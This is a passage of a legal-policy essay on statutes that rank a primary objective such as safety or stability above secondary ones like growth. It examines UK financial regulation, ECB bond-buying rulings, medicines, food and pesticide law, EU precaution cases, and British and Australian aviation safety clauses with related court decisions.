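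The section doesn't require regulators to estimate how much their growth measures reduce financial stability. David Aikman, a professor who gave evidence to the Treasury Committee, had warned that growth and competitiveness are easier to measure than resilience, so regulators might focus on "the thing that you are being held to account for". The reporting duty makes this more likely. A drafter could correct the imbalance by requiring each report to cover both growth and stability.

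The PRA responded with a framework built on three foundations, the first of which is trust in the British financial system, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes speech on the role of research in prudential regulation* (2026). David Bailey, the PRA official who described the framework, said that growth must not come at the expense of financial stability. The FCA held a research competition on growth and competitiveness and released the findings in June 2025, as reported by FIN., a news site on financial regulation. These responses are evidence that the objective put growth on the regulators' agendas, but much weaker evidence that the economy grew as a result, which would be very difficult to establish over two years.

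In *Growing pains: clarity and culture change required*, published on 13 June 2025, the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee criticised the regulators mainly for their aversion to risk, slow processes and unclear expectations of firms. It was therefore asking them to behave differently under the existing ranking of objectives. The FCA published a statement on its commitment to growth the same day. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys wrote that the two documents show how complex it is to promote growth without compromising the FCA's primary objectives.

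The Treasury and the FCA replied in September. The committee welcomed the government's first steps but challenged the Treasury's reply in a formal response (A&O Shearman, *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report on growth and competitiveness*, 2025). The Lords debated the committee's report in March 2026 (Hansard, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)*, 2026).

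In July 2026 the Governor, Andrew Bailey, gave a speech on growth and regulation to financiers at the Mansion House in London. In *Growth and regulation* (2026), he never mentions the secondary objective. He accepts that Britain has a growth problem. By his figures, the economy's sustainable growth rate fell from about 2.8% a year in the fifteen years before the financial crisis to 1.3% in the fifteen years after it. But he thinks regulators should start by defining the result they want, not by asking whether there is too much or too little regulation, and then design rules that achieve that result with the fewest side effects.

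He applies this to bank capital, the money from shareholders and other investors that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Bailey argues that the total amount of capital in the banking system can grow. People who want lower requirements often assume that it is fixed, so that requiring less capital for each loan would free the rest for more lending. Bailey says that banks whose returns exceed the cost of their capital can justify retaining profits, which adds to their capital and lets them lend more. Returns at the major British banks were below 10% for much of the period after the crisis and reached 15.4% earlier in 2026. He also argues that weak regulation tends to raise the cost of capital.

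This is a good answer to the fixed-amount argument, but it doesn't settle how much capital is enough. High returns show that banks can afford the present requirements, but a somewhat lower requirement might still produce more lending at little extra risk. Bailey accepts that not every rule is perfect and that the level of capital is open to debate, as long as the debate stays "within the context of maintaining financial stability".

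A year earlier he told MPs more bluntly that "there isn't a trade-off between financial stability and growth" (Partington, 2025, *Bank governor says weakening rules risks repeat of 2008 crisis*). He is surely right that a financial crisis is terrible for growth, but the claim is doubtful at the margin. If it were always true, nobody would need to rank the two goals.

A regulator that treats growth as a product of stability can resist demands to loosen rules for the sake of growth. It can also loosen a rule and describe the change as good for stability. The Governor presented the Bank's capital changes of the previous week this way, as removing "some anomalies" within the objective of financial stability. The changes may well have been harmless. But when a regulator explains every decision by its primary objective, outsiders can't easily tell whether the secondary one influenced it.

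The speech also shows a primary objective leading to caution. Bailey expects AI to raise growth, but he describes frontier models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems as a major threat to financial stability. He wants public authorities to coordinate the testing of such models internationally before they are widely released.

### Treasury letters and political pressure

The Treasury can formally write to the regulators with recommendations about the government's economic policy, to which they should have regard. In March 2021 it asked them to consider competition, growth, competitiveness, innovation, trade, better outcomes for consumers, and climate change. The 2023 Act also lets the Treasury make recommendations about how the FCA should carry out its growth duty. These letters have little legal force and can't change the order of a regulator's objectives.

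Ministers also put pressure on regulators outside the statute. *Andrew Bailey*, an article in the newspaper City AM, reports that Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, said in her first Mansion House speech that regulation after the financial crisis had gone "too far". On Christmas Eve 2024 she wrote to 17 regulators demanding ideas to make companies more competitive. She later told the BBC that the economy couldn't grow "if the regulators keep doing what they're doing". She returned to the theme in July 2026 with plans to increase lending and investment, according to the government's *Mansion House 2026* (2026).

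A critic who wanted to show that growth had become the first objective in practice would need a decision in which a regulator accepted more danger for the sake of growth and could not convincingly justify it under its primary objective. The best candidate is the PRA's decision in January 2025, less than a month after the Christmas Eve letter, to postpone the latest Basel capital standards by a year, to January 2027. The PRA consulted the Treasury and openly cited competitiveness and growth, along with uncertainty about when the United States would adopt the standards.

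Growth clearly influenced the timing of a safety measure in that case. But the PRA kept the existing capital rules in force and didn't abandon the new ones, and it could reasonably argue that it was still advancing soundness, only more slowly. The decision also shows a weakness in the condition about international standards. If other countries delay, a regulator can wait for them and still claim to be aligning with the standards, so a minimum standard that depends on an international agreement may arrive late.

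There is evidence of resistance too. Bailey made his remark to MPs in July 2025, a week after a Mansion House speech by Reeves, and Partington reported it as a warning to the Chancellor against radically weakening banking rules. A central bank governor with a fixed term and an international reputation can say such things more safely than the head of a small regulator who hopes for reappointment.

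Letters from ministers, hearings and compulsory reports can put a secondary goal at the top of a regulator's agenda without anyone breaking the law. The evidence that growth has displaced stability in regulators' decisions is thin, although the period has been short and has included no British banking crisis like that of 2008. The Treasury Committee worried about what happens as memories of that crisis fade, and promised to watch for undue pressure from the Treasury. A drafter could help by requiring ministers to publish every such letter and barring them from making recommendations about safety decisions. The mandate could also require a regulator that cites growth in a decision to state how it expects that decision to affect safety.

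### The same ranking before European judges

The best-known court cases on a ranked mandate of this kind come from central banking. Under Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the primary objective of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks is price stability. They must also support the EU's general economic policies "without prejudice to" that objective. This limit differs slightly from the one in section 25, which lets the PRA pursue growth only in ways that also advance soundness. As the treaty is worded, a measure with no effect on prices could still support economic policy.

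The EU treaties put the ECB in charge of monetary policy for the euro but leave economic policy mainly to the member states. When the ECB began to support government bond markets, opponents argued that it was making economic policy under the pretext of price stability.

*Gauweiler* (2015) concerned a plan, announced by the ECB in 2012 during the euro crisis but never used, to buy the bonds of troubled countries that had accepted the conditions of a rescue programme. Peter Gauweiler, a German politician, and others complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice. The EU judges classified the plan as monetary policy, mainly because of its objective but also because of the instruments it used. The ECB's stated aim was to make its monetary policy work again across the euro area, which served price stability. The plan might also help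 to hold the euro together, but the judges treated that as an indirect effect that did not make it economic policy.

They then asked whether the plan was proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim and no more extensive than necessary. Because the ECB has to make difficult technical forecasts, they gave it broad discretion and looked for manifest errors, but found none.

*Weiss* (2018) applied the same reasoning to a programme that the ECB did use. From 2015 the central banks bought public bonds, eventually worth more than €2 trillion, to bring inflation back up towards 2%. The Court of Justice rejected the challengers' argument that the effects on governments and commercial banks were too large and too predictable to count as indirect. It held that a central bank can't influence inflation without affecting the rest of the economy, so even effects that the ECB foresaw and accepted didn't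 change the nature of the programme.

In May 2020 the German court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow that ruling. It objected that if a court accepts the ECB's declared aim and checks only lightly for errors, the ECB can pursue almost any economic policy by describing it as a response to inflation. It criticised the "unconditional pursuit" of the inflation target without regard to the programme's effects on savers, house prices, public debt and companies that would otherwise have failed. In the court's view, proportionality required the ECB to weigh these effects against the monetary benefit. Unless the ECB showed within three months that it had done so, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part in the programme.

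The judgment had little practical effect. The ECB supplied documents explaining its reasoning, the German government and parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the German court rejected an attempt to enforce the judgment further.

Neither court had to decide whether a central bank may sacrifice its primary objective for a secondary one, so the cases don't show how firmly judges would defend the ranking. Under the EU judges' approach, a regulator has wide freedom if it can connect a decision to its primary objective, whatever else the decision achieves. That would protect a cautious safety regulator if companies it had restricted sued, but it would also protect a regulator that relaxed a rule to promote growth and gave a plausible safety reason.

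The German approach would catch more such pretexts, but a regulator that ordered a halt for safety reasons would have to show that it had weighed the economic damage, even though safety was its first objective. A company could then challenge the order by finding a cost the regulator had missed. British financial regulators already have a mild duty of this sort, since one of their regulatory principles is that a burden should be proportionate to its benefits. If lawmakers want a regulator to be able to act on a serious danger before anyone has measured the economic cost, they have to write that exception into the statute.

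## Medicines, food and pesticides: public health as the first objective

Section 25 ranks growth below financial soundness mainly through a condition, and no clause specifies what the regulators should do when the two conflict. Laws on medicines, food and pesticides are often more direct. Several set public health as the first goal, and manufacturers with a lot of money at stake have challenged the results in court.

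### How Britain's medicines Bill gained an "overarching objective"

Much of Britain's medicines law came from the EU, so after Brexit ministers wanted a power to change it. The government's Medicines and Medical Devices Bill, introduced in February 2020, required a minister making regulations about human medicines to have regard to the safety of medicines, their availability, and how attractive the country was as a place to run clinical trials or supply medicines. The Bill did not rank the three, so a minister could lawfully have given safety little weight and concentrated on attracting drug companies.

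Parliament debated the Bill during a public argument about products that had injured patients. An independent review was examining how the health system had handled complaints about several of these products, including pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trade news site MedTech Dive reported the government added a database of implanted devices in response. The Act also created a Patient Safety Commissioner. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the commissioner can require information from public bodies but can't intervene in individual cases.

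By the time the Bill became law in February 2021, section 2 of the *Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021* had a different structure.

| | Bill, February 2020 | Act, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First goal | None | "safeguarding public health" |
| Safety and availability | Have regard to both | Have regard to both when judging whether regulations serve the first goal |
| Industry | Have regard to the country's attractiveness for trials and supply | Have regard, for the same purpose, to whether it is likely to be seen as a "favourable place" for research, trials, manufacture and supply |
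| Changes that may affect safety | No special test | Allowed only if the minister considers that the benefits outweigh the risks |

The industrial factor remains and is now broader, covering research and manufacturing. But the minister considers it only when deciding whether regulations would contribute to public health. The country's appeal to drug companies therefore counts as a possible means to health, not as a competing goal. That makes some sense, because patients in Britain can't benefit from a medicine that no company will sell there. But it also lets a minister who favours industry defend almost any concession to manufacturers on the grounds that it might improve the supply of medicines, and a court would be reluctant to reject that argument.

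The test of benefits and risks applies whenever regulations "may have an impact" on safety, so the minister can't avoid it by calling the danger unproven. But the minister may still make medicines less safe if the benefits are large enough, so the test is not a safety floor. To use invented numbers, the minister could reasonably allow shorter trials that would cause 200 more serious side effects a year but give 2,000 patients an effective treatment sooner.

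If the only benefit were £300m of investment, the test on its own might still permit the change, because the Act doesn't limit "benefits" to health. The overarching objective should prevent it, because the regulations would do nothing to safeguard public health. A drafter could remove the doubt by writing "benefits to patients or public health". The Act also leaves the weighing to what the minister "considers", which makes the result hard to challenge in court.

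The objective requires the British minister who makes the regulations to put public health first. It doesn't directly govern the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency when it decides whether to license a particular drug. The growth duty requires the agency to consider growth in its decisions, but doesn't cover the minister's regulations. Other medicines law still requires the agency to assess a drug's safety, but a drafter who wants one ranking throughout a system has to apply it to both making the regulations and deciding individual cases.

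The Act treats veterinary medicines differently. Gordons Partnership's *Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021*, a law firm's guide, lists three alternative aims: animal health and welfare, public health and safety, or environmental protection. The word "or" creates the same weakness as in the Financial Conduct Authority's list of operational objectives. An antibiotic could satisfy the objective by helping pigs, even if it bred bacteria dangerous to people.

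The Act gives ministers wide powers, so the objective is one of the main limits on what they can do without a new Act. The University of Birmingham's *The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 & Uncertain Regulatory Futures* criticises those powers as too broad and warns that they may make changes harder for Parliament and the public to scrutinise.

The Health Bill of May 2026 would loosen that scrutiny. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, it would change the duty to consult on medicines regulations and move some of them from the affirmative procedure, in which both Houses must approve a draft, to the negative one, in which regulations stand unless a House objects. Further amendments proposed at report stage would let ministers create a licensing regime for medical devices, update regulations faster and share more information with other regulators. None of the changes in the summary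 alters the overarching objective, but that objective depends on somebody noticing when a minister neglects it, and fewer people would be checking. Whether it covered device licensing would also depend on where Parliament put the new power, because an objective attached to one section doesn't automatically govern a power created in another.

### A ranked list of food objectives in Australia and New Zealand

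Food Standards Australia New Zealand is a joint authority that develops food standards for the two countries. Section 18 of the *Food Standards Australia New Zealand Act 1991* gives it three objectives "in descending priority order": protecting public health and safety, giving consumers enough information to make informed choices, and preventing misleading or deceptive conduct.

A separate subsection lists matters to which the authority must also have regard, including the best available scientific evidence, consistency with international standards, and the desirability of an efficient and internationally competitive food industry. Competitiveness is therefore outside the ranked list of objectives and is a weaker kind of duty. Britain's *Food Standards Act 1999* does something similar more simply, by making the protection of public health the Food Standards Agency's "main objective".

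The Australian list is useful because it also ranks the protective goals against one another. A cereal maker's health claim about fibre may be true, and shoppers may want to read it, but it could also persuade them to eat more sugar. The food code that Australia shares with New Zealand bars health claims on products that score too badly for nutrients such as sugar, salt and saturated fat. The rule keeps some accurate information from shoppers to protect their health, which is consistent with the order of goals in the statute.

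The authority works through section 18 in its assessment reports, normally covering the three objectives first and then the matters it must have regard to. Other provisions of the Act require it to consider whether the costs of a measure outweigh its benefits, so the ranking of objectives doesn't exclude economics from the analysis.

Warning labels about drinking in pregnancy are an example. In 2020 ministers asked the authority to reconsider its label design for alcoholic drinks after producers complained about the cost of printing in the required colours. The authority changed the wording but kept the colours, and ministers accepted the revised label. Producers' costs led to a review but didn't block the measure, though one case can't establish how the authority behaves when the health benefit is smaller or the cost to industry is larger.

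Governments have restated the ranking in policy. The *Overarching Strategic Statement for the Food Regulatory System* (Food Regulation, 2023) includes a strong and sustainable food industry among the system's aims, partly for the general economic benefit of both countries, but makes public health and safety the "overriding priority".

Much of the argument over reform has been about what "public health and safety" covers. A contaminated batch of lettuce makes people ill within days, and an investigator can often trace the source. Salt and sugar harm people over decades, and their effects are hard to separate from those of smoking, lack of exercise and the rest of a person's diet. In 2014 the authority's board endorsed a statement that the authority assesses long-term as well as short-term risks, but health groups think it neglects the long-term ones.

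Dietitians Australia's *Review of the Food Standards Australia New Zealand Act 1991 draft RIS* (2021) supported an option in that year's draft reform paper to clarify the definition of protecting public health and safety. The George Institute's *Review of the Food Standards Australia New Zealand Act 1991* (2024) accepted that the immediate safety of food was largely assured, but argued that the system was failing on diet-related disease, which was still increasing. If that is right, putting health first has done little about the kind of harm that officials find hardest to attribute to a product. A statute that ranks "safety" first should therefore state whether the term covers slow, diffuse and cumulative harms.

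Dietitians Australia also identified a problem that no change to section 18 would fix. Companies that want a standard changed make applications, which have statutory deadlines, but the authority develops many public health measures through its own proposals. Dietitians Australia wanted Parliament to give proposals deadlines no longer than those for applications, and at least as many resources. An authority with too few staff will naturally do the work that has a deadline, so commercial applications could still take up most of its time even if it put health first in every decision.

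### Canada's separate tests for risk and value

Section 4 of Canada's Pest Control Products Act, as Parliament passed it in 2002, makes it the Minister of Health's "primary objective" to prevent unacceptable risks to people and the environment from pesticides. The minister must also support sustainable development, encourage lower-risk products and inform the public, but only in ways "consistent with, and in furtherance of" the primary objective. Work on these secondary goals must therefore help prevent unacceptable risks. That is stricter than the "without prejudice" wording in the European Central Bank's mandate, which requires only that work on secondary goals not interfere with the primary one.

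The Act also defines acceptable risk as reasonable certainty that using the product under its conditions of registration will not harm human health, future generations or the environment. Many ranked mandates leave the equivalent term undefined. Section 25 of Britain's financial services Act, for example, doesn't specify how sound a bank must be before the regulator may consider growth.

Economic effects are considered in a second test, which requires a pesticide to have acceptable "value". This covers how well the product works and can include its social and economic impact. The minister has to be satisfied about risk and value separately. A product that fails the risk test doesn't qualify even if it would add $500m to the harvest, and neither does a harmless but ineffective one. Economic value therefore matters only for products that meet the safety floor. Officials still judge what counts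 as "reasonable certainty", so a lenient regulator could lower that floor without admitting to any trade-off.

The Federal Court of Appeal considered the Act in *Safe Food Matters* (2022). The Pest Management Regulatory Agency, which administers the Act for the minister, had decided in 2017 to keep the weedkiller glyphosate on the market. Safe Food Matters, a small non-profit, objected. It was particularly concerned about farmers spraying crops shortly before harvest to dry them out. The agency refused its request for an independent panel to review the science.

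The court found the refusal unreasonable because the agency hadn't adequately explained how its decision fitted the legislation, including the Act's protective purpose. It sent the request back for a new decision, with guidance, but neither ordered the agency to appoint a panel nor found glyphosate dangerous. The primary objective thus helped a claimant get better reasons on a procedural question, which is more than a duty merely to consider safety usually achieves, but much less than a ruling that safety must prevail.

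Canadian farm and pesticide industry groups have pressed for the agency to take more account of competitiveness. If Parliament agreed, the effect would depend on where in the Act it made the change. It could add a goal such as affordable food to the ancillary list in section 4, where the goal would have to further the prevention of unacceptable risks. Adding it to the definition of acceptable risk would be far more serious, because the agency could then accept a more dangerous pesticide if it lowered the price of bread. Preventing unacceptable risks would still be the Act's "primary objective", but the meaning of that objective would have changed.

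### European judges put health before economic interests

EU judges have been much more willing than British ones to say that health takes priority over money, and they have said so in disputes where companies lost whole markets. The leading case concerned antibiotics in animal feed. Farmers used to give healthy livestock low doses to make them grow faster. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of these additives because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, according to the case note *Precautionary Principle*.

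Pfizer asked the court to suspend the ban while it considered the case, but the court's president refused in 1999. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union reports that he weighed the companies' losses against the danger, could not rule out the spread of resistance to humans, and held that public health must take precedence over economic considerations.

The full judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), also went against Pfizer. The Council's own scientific advisers had not found an immediate risk from virginiamycin. The court allowed the Council to depart from their opinion as long as it had scientific reasons of comparable quality, and repeated that health comes before economic considerations. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the court rejected Pfizer's complaints about the risk assessment, the precautionary principle and the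 Council's stated reasons.

The academic commentary *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court in First Instance* criticises the judges for applying their own requirements leniently, including the requirement that a risk assessment be as thorough as possible. The criticism has merit, because a court that sets strict conditions for precaution but accepts weak compliance leaves regulators with considerable discretion and companies with little idea of what evidence will be enough.

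Even these courts limit the priority given to health. In a 2000 order about withdrawing the authorisation of certain medicines, published by BAILII, a judge accepted that health "must unquestionably" come before economic considerations, but added that merely invoking health can't end the court's examination of the case. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Case Law*, a regulator's choice of protection must be consistent with the priority of health, proportionality and non-discrimination. A regulator can't justify choosing the more expensive of two equally safe options on the ground that health comes first.

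EU pesticide law also ranks its objectives, but oddly does so in the preamble. Regulation 1107/2009 aims both to protect health and the environment and to improve the internal market and farm production. Recital 8 places a high level of protection alongside the competitiveness of European agriculture. Under recital 24, protecting health and the environment should take priority over improving plant production when authorities authorise pesticides.

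A recital explains a law and helps judges to interpret it, but has no binding force of its own and can't override an article. Recital 24 therefore supports a protective reading where the articles are unclear. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the EU's General Court drew its main statements about precedence from the Treaty and earlier judgments rather than from recital 24, and cited recitals 8 and 10 on precaution and on what industry must demonstrate. It held that environmental protection may justify even "substantial" economic harm to some businesses. A legislature without two decades of helpful case law would be unwise to rank its objectives only in a preamble.

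### Acting on incomplete evidence

The same judgment describes the precautionary principle in detail. Under this principle, public authorities may act against a risk to health, safety or the environment before anyone has proved that the risk is real or how serious it is. The case concerned three neonicotinoids made by Bayer and Syngenta, insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds. The European Commission restricted them in May 2013 to protect bees.

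The early evidence was suggestive but incomplete. Three studies published in 2012 found that doses too low to kill bees outright still affected them, for example by reducing the number of foragers that returned to the hive. The European Food Safety Authority thought most of these doses were probably higher than bees would encounter in the field over the same period, and called for more research. In January 2013, after about eight months' work on a wider assessment, it identified high acute risks from several uses and many gaps in the data. Filling those gaps would have taken at least another year or two.

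The General Court divides precaution into stages. The authority identifies a possible harm. Scientists then assess how likely and serious it is, as well as the evidence allows, and the political institutions decide how much risk society should accept. If the estimated risk exceeds that level, the authority acts to reduce it. The institutions can't act on mere conjecture or demand zero risk, which the court says doesn't exist in practice.

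This leaves the level of acceptable risk partly to the authority that decides each case. A minimum standard that the legislature sets beforehand is firmer, and the 2009 regulation contained one for bees. It required either that honeybees' exposure be "negligible" or that the pesticide have no unacceptable effects on colony survival and development. *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), a press release from the General Court of the European Union, says that the risks justified the restrictions in view of these much stricter requirements. The specific criterion probably did more to win the case than the general statement that health comes first.

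The rules on proof matter just as much. A company that wants approval for a new pesticide ingredient must show that the ingredient meets the criteria. When the Commission reviews an existing approval, it must show that the ingredient no longer meets them. It can do so with "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt, without resolving the scientific uncertainty.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Bayer's appeal in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). The judges held that the Commission needs no stronger evidence against a pesticide already on sale than against a new one. Once the Commission raises reasonable doubt, the burden of proof returns to the company. The Commission also doesn't have to carry out an exhaustive assessment or wait for ongoing studies.

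The lower court had held that the Commission needed new scientific knowledge before it could open a review. The Court of Justice called this an error, because the regulation lets the Commission review an approval "at any time". This power is valuable to a safety regulator, which might never obtain evidence of a change if it had to prove the change before opening a review.

The judges were fairly open about the drawbacks of precaution. They accepted that the early deadline might leave the authority unable to rule out risks that didn't exist. Some restrictions will therefore fall on harmless products. Farmers may also replace a restricted pesticide with one that does more damage, and the Commission admitted that it lacked a complete overview of the alternatives. These objections are stronger where the harm is reversible and better evidence is only a few months away, and weaker where waiting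 could allow irreversible damage. The General Court lets an authority consider severity and reversibility but doesn't say how much weight to give them.

Environmental groups can also invoke the precautionary principle. In *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025), the applicant argued that the Commission had infringed the principle and wrongly balanced the competing interests by extending a pesticide's approval. But the principle generally allows a regulator to act and doesn't always require it to, so a claimant who wants more protection has a harder case than a regulator defending a restriction. A drafter who wants the regulator to act once a danger reaches a certain level has to write "must" and define that level.

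### Health comes first, but the regulator must still consider costs

BASF, another chemicals company, largely won its case in the General Court on the day that Bayer and Syngenta lost theirs. The Commission had also restricted BASF's insecticide fipronil in 2013. The court annulled the main restrictions because the Commission had not first assessed how acting or not acting would affect the interests at stake. It held that skipping this assessment breached the precautionary principle itself, rather than a separate rule that competes with precaution.

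Bayer and Syngenta made the same complaint about the neonicotinoids, citing a study they had commissioned on the damage restrictions would do to the economy, jobs and the environment. The court found that the Commission had done enough. An annex to an internal note of January 2013 had summarised for the responsible commissioner the study's main results and the views of environmental groups, which wanted a total ban. The court required no formal report or precise figures, since precaution is needed only when an authority does not know all the consequences.

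The court also pointed out that Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses for years without reporting harm to farming. Syngenta replied that "if one does not look one will not find". This objection is fair because a government has little reason to publicise harm from its own ban. The judges still let the Commission rely on the absence of reported harm. They added that member states could grant exemptions of up to 120 days where farmers had no alternative. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that states can't use these exemptions to allow treated seeds that EU law has expressly prohibited, so the restrictions now cost farmers more than the 2018 judgment assumed.

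The duty to examine costs is much lighter than the German constitutional court's demand that the European Central Bank show that it had properly weighed economic effects. An official could meet the duty in a few pages. The Commission lost the fipronil case because it hadn't written them, even though it was acting under a principle that puts health first. A regulator with evidence of an imminent accident might not have time to write them. A statute could let it issue a temporary halt immediately and record the likely costs and benefits within, say, 30 days. The statute could also provide that a late or incomplete record doesn't by itself invalidate the halt.

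## Transport safety: clauses that give safety priority

Australia's food law ranks its objectives by listing them in order, while some British transport laws name the duties that must give way to safety. Section 2 of the *Transport Act 2000* governs how the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates air traffic services. The CAA must act "so as to maintain a high standard of safety", and this duty has "priority over the application of" four other subsections. These cover the interests of aircraft operators, airports and passengers; the efficiency and finances of licence holders; international obligations; and environmental guidance. If these other considerations conflict with one another, the CAA applies them as it thinks reasonable.

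The CAA has to maintain a high standard of safety, not the highest possible one, which avoids the absurd results of lexical priority. But the section doesn't define "high", so the CAA is left to set the standard.

The priority clause also omits some duties. Subsection (6) requires the CAA to impose on licence holders only "the minimum restrictions" consistent with exercising its functions, but the clause doesn't list this among the duties that safety overrides. A company could therefore argue that safety doesn't outrank it. That argument would probably fail, because the CAA must exercise those functions safely, so the minimum includes any restriction that safety requires. The clause also leaves out duties in other Acts, such as the growth duty where it applies. Giving safety priority over "any other duty, in this or any other Act" would have prevented arguments about either omission.

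Section 1 of the *Transport Act 2000* puts the same duty, with the same priority, on the Transport Secretary. Ministers and the regulator therefore follow the same ranking, which Britain's medicines legislation didn't achieve. Section 70 repeats the clause for the CAA's airspace decisions, and the CAA's *Legislative framework to airspace change* explains it accurately. The government's *Air navigation guidance 2026* is less clear. It calls safety an "overriding need", but then says that the CAA "must balance these factors", including safety and efficiency, as section 70 provides. Section 70 prevails over the guidance, but an official who read only the guidance might treat safety as one factor among several.

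### Whose safety comes first

The *Space Industry Act 2018* has a similar clause for rocket launches and other spaceflight. Under section 2, the regulator must act "with a view to securing public safety", and that duty has priority over other matters, including operators' requirements, environmental objectives, international obligations and even national security.

The interests of people on board the spacecraft are also in the lower list. The Act defines public safety as the health and safety of members of the public and the safety of their property, but ministers may make regulations excluding anyone who is voluntarily close to a source of danger. There is a reasonable case for this, because passengers, unlike people living under the flight path, can decide whether the flight is worth the risk. But if the definition excluded the people in most danger, "safety comes first" could mean much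 less than most people would assume.

According to the CAA's *Safety requirements*, an applicant for a launch or spaceport licence under the Act must submit a safety case, which shows how it has identified the hazards. The regulator can put safety first only if it knows about the risks.

### Australia's "most important consideration"

Section 9A of Australia's Civil Aviation Act 1988 requires the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) to "regard the safety of air navigation as the most important consideration" in everything it does. This is slightly weaker than the British wording. If an official gave safety a weight of 40, cost 35 and convenience 25, safety would be the most important consideration, but the other two together would outweigh it. Under a clause that gives safety priority over the other duties, the official couldn't combine them to outweigh safety.

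By 2018 many people in general aviation, which includes private flying and flight training, blamed CASA's rules for the decline of their industry. *Bills Digest No. 10, 2019–20* (2019), Joseph Ayoub's briefing for the Australian Parliament, describes the campaign to change section 9A. Dick Smith, a former chairman of CASA, proposed requiring CASA to consider cost when performing its functions. An industry summit with more than 100 delegates also called for the section to be amended.

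Parliament gave them part of what they wanted. The *Civil Aviation Amendment Act 2019*, in force since 7 November 2019, added a third subsection that requires CASA, when it develops aviation safety standards, to consider their "economic and cost impact" on individuals, businesses and the community, and to take into account the different risks in different parts of the industry. The subsection begins "Subject to subsection (1)", so the new duty ranks below safety. It applies only when CASA makes standards, whereas Smith's proposal covered CASA's functions generally. CASA therefore has no statutory duty to consider cost when it grounds an aircraft or cancels a licence.

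The amendment probably changed little in practice. The *Civil Aviation Amendment Bill 2019 Explanatory Memorandum* (2019) described it as putting existing regulatory practice into legislation, and CASA had already told staff in a 2015 directive not to impose unnecessary costs. Anthony Albanese, then the opposition's transport spokesman, supported the Bill but accepted that some in the industry would think it too weak. The amendment's main legal effect is that a company can now challenge a standard if CASA didn't consider the cost at all. The minister, Michael McCormack, said in *Australia's commitment to aviation continues* (2019) that the Bill would keep safety first "without unnecessarily restricting innovation and growth", although the amendment mentions neither innovation nor growth.

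CASA applies a different test to some applications for exemptions from its rules. It must treat the preservation of "an acceptable level of safety" as paramount, according to an explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025). Since the priority is an acceptable level of safety, CASA doesn't have to refuse every exemption that adds some risk.

### What Australian courts have done with section 9A

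In *Anderson v Civil Aviation Safety Authority* (2013), a helicopter pilot who had lost his commercial licence argued that the tribunal reviewing CASA's decision should have considered the hardship he would suffer. CASA replied that the law forbade this. Justice Jagot of the Federal Court rejected both arguments, holding that the tribunal could, but didn't have to, consider hardship when deciding whether to cancel, suspend or vary the licence. However, she also held that section 9A bound the tribunal as well as CASA, and that departing from it because of hardship "or otherwise" would be an error of law.

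The clause therefore has more legal force than a duty to have regard to safety. But anyone challenging a decision would still have to prove that the decision-maker ranked something else above safety, and an official can easily write that safety was the most important consideration and the remaining risk was acceptable.

Section 9A also influenced a court's decision in *Ekinci v Civil Aviation Safety Authority* (2014). CASA had cancelled the operating certificates of two aviation companies. Section 9A didn't stop the tribunal from replacing the cancellations with conditions, one of which required both companies to employ a chief executive other than their owner, Reha Ekinci. He asked the Federal Court to suspend that condition until it heard his appeal. The judge refused, partly because of section 9A, although he thought Ekinci had a serious argument that the tribunal had treated him unfairly,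 and sympathised with the people whose businesses and jobs were at risk. He recommended an early hearing.

*Angel Flight Australia v Civil Aviation Safety Authority* (2021) is the most useful case for a regulator acting on thin evidence. Angel Flight is a charity whose volunteer pilots fly patients to medical appointments. Crashes on its flights in 2011 and 2017 killed six people. In 2019 the Civil Aviation Safety Authority imposed conditions on the pilots of such flights, including more flying experience and stricter aircraft maintenance.

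CASA relied on data that put the fatal accident rate for community flights at 5.4 times the rate for other private, business and sport flying. A director of Angel Flight used the charity's records to calculate a rate of about 40 fatal accidents per million hours between 2005 and 2017, compared with about 20 for private operations. He argued that the difference wasn't statistically significant because there had been only two fatal crashes. The charity's lawyers called CASA's reasoning little more than "well-meaning intuition".

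The judge gave the director's analysis little weight, partly because he wasn't independent and hadn't produced the underlying data. More importantly, he held that CASA needed only a rational and reasonable basis for its view that these flights were riskier, not a statistically significant difference, and that it had such a basis. For example, volunteers often flew to unfamiliar places and might feel under pressure to finish a flight because of a passenger's illness. The priority clause, section 9A, didn't decide the case alone, since the judge also relied on the Act's stated object of preventing accidents and its power to regulate safe flight. But his reasoning suits rare accidents very well, because a regulator that needed statistically significant results would have to wait for more crashes before acting.

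In *Angel Flight* the judge also linked the maintenance conditions to CASA's function of making safety standards. The 2019 amendment might therefore require CASA to consider the cost of similar conditions before imposing them today.

The court went further in *Nam v Civil Aviation Safety Authority* (2026). Oliver Nam, a commercial pilot, took Ritalin for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A first tribunal found that his condition was very mild, that he had no side effects from the drug, and that neither the condition nor the drug made him fail the detailed medical standards. CASA still refused him a medical certificate, relying on a general regulation that allows it to grant one only if this is unlikely to harm air safety. A second tribunal agreed with CASA, mainly because nobody knew how the drug would affect him while flying at altitude.

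Nam argued that the general regulation concerned a pilot's character, so CASA couldn't use it to reopen the medical question. Justice Hespe disagreed. She read the regulations in light of section 9A and thought it would be "antithetical" to that section if they compelled CASA to issue a certificate that it reasonably believed would endanger flights. The priority clause therefore helped preserve CASA's power to refuse someone who had met every specific medical standard. That power is valuable when the standards miss a new danger, but it was hard on Nam, who lost for lack of research that he could hardly do himself.

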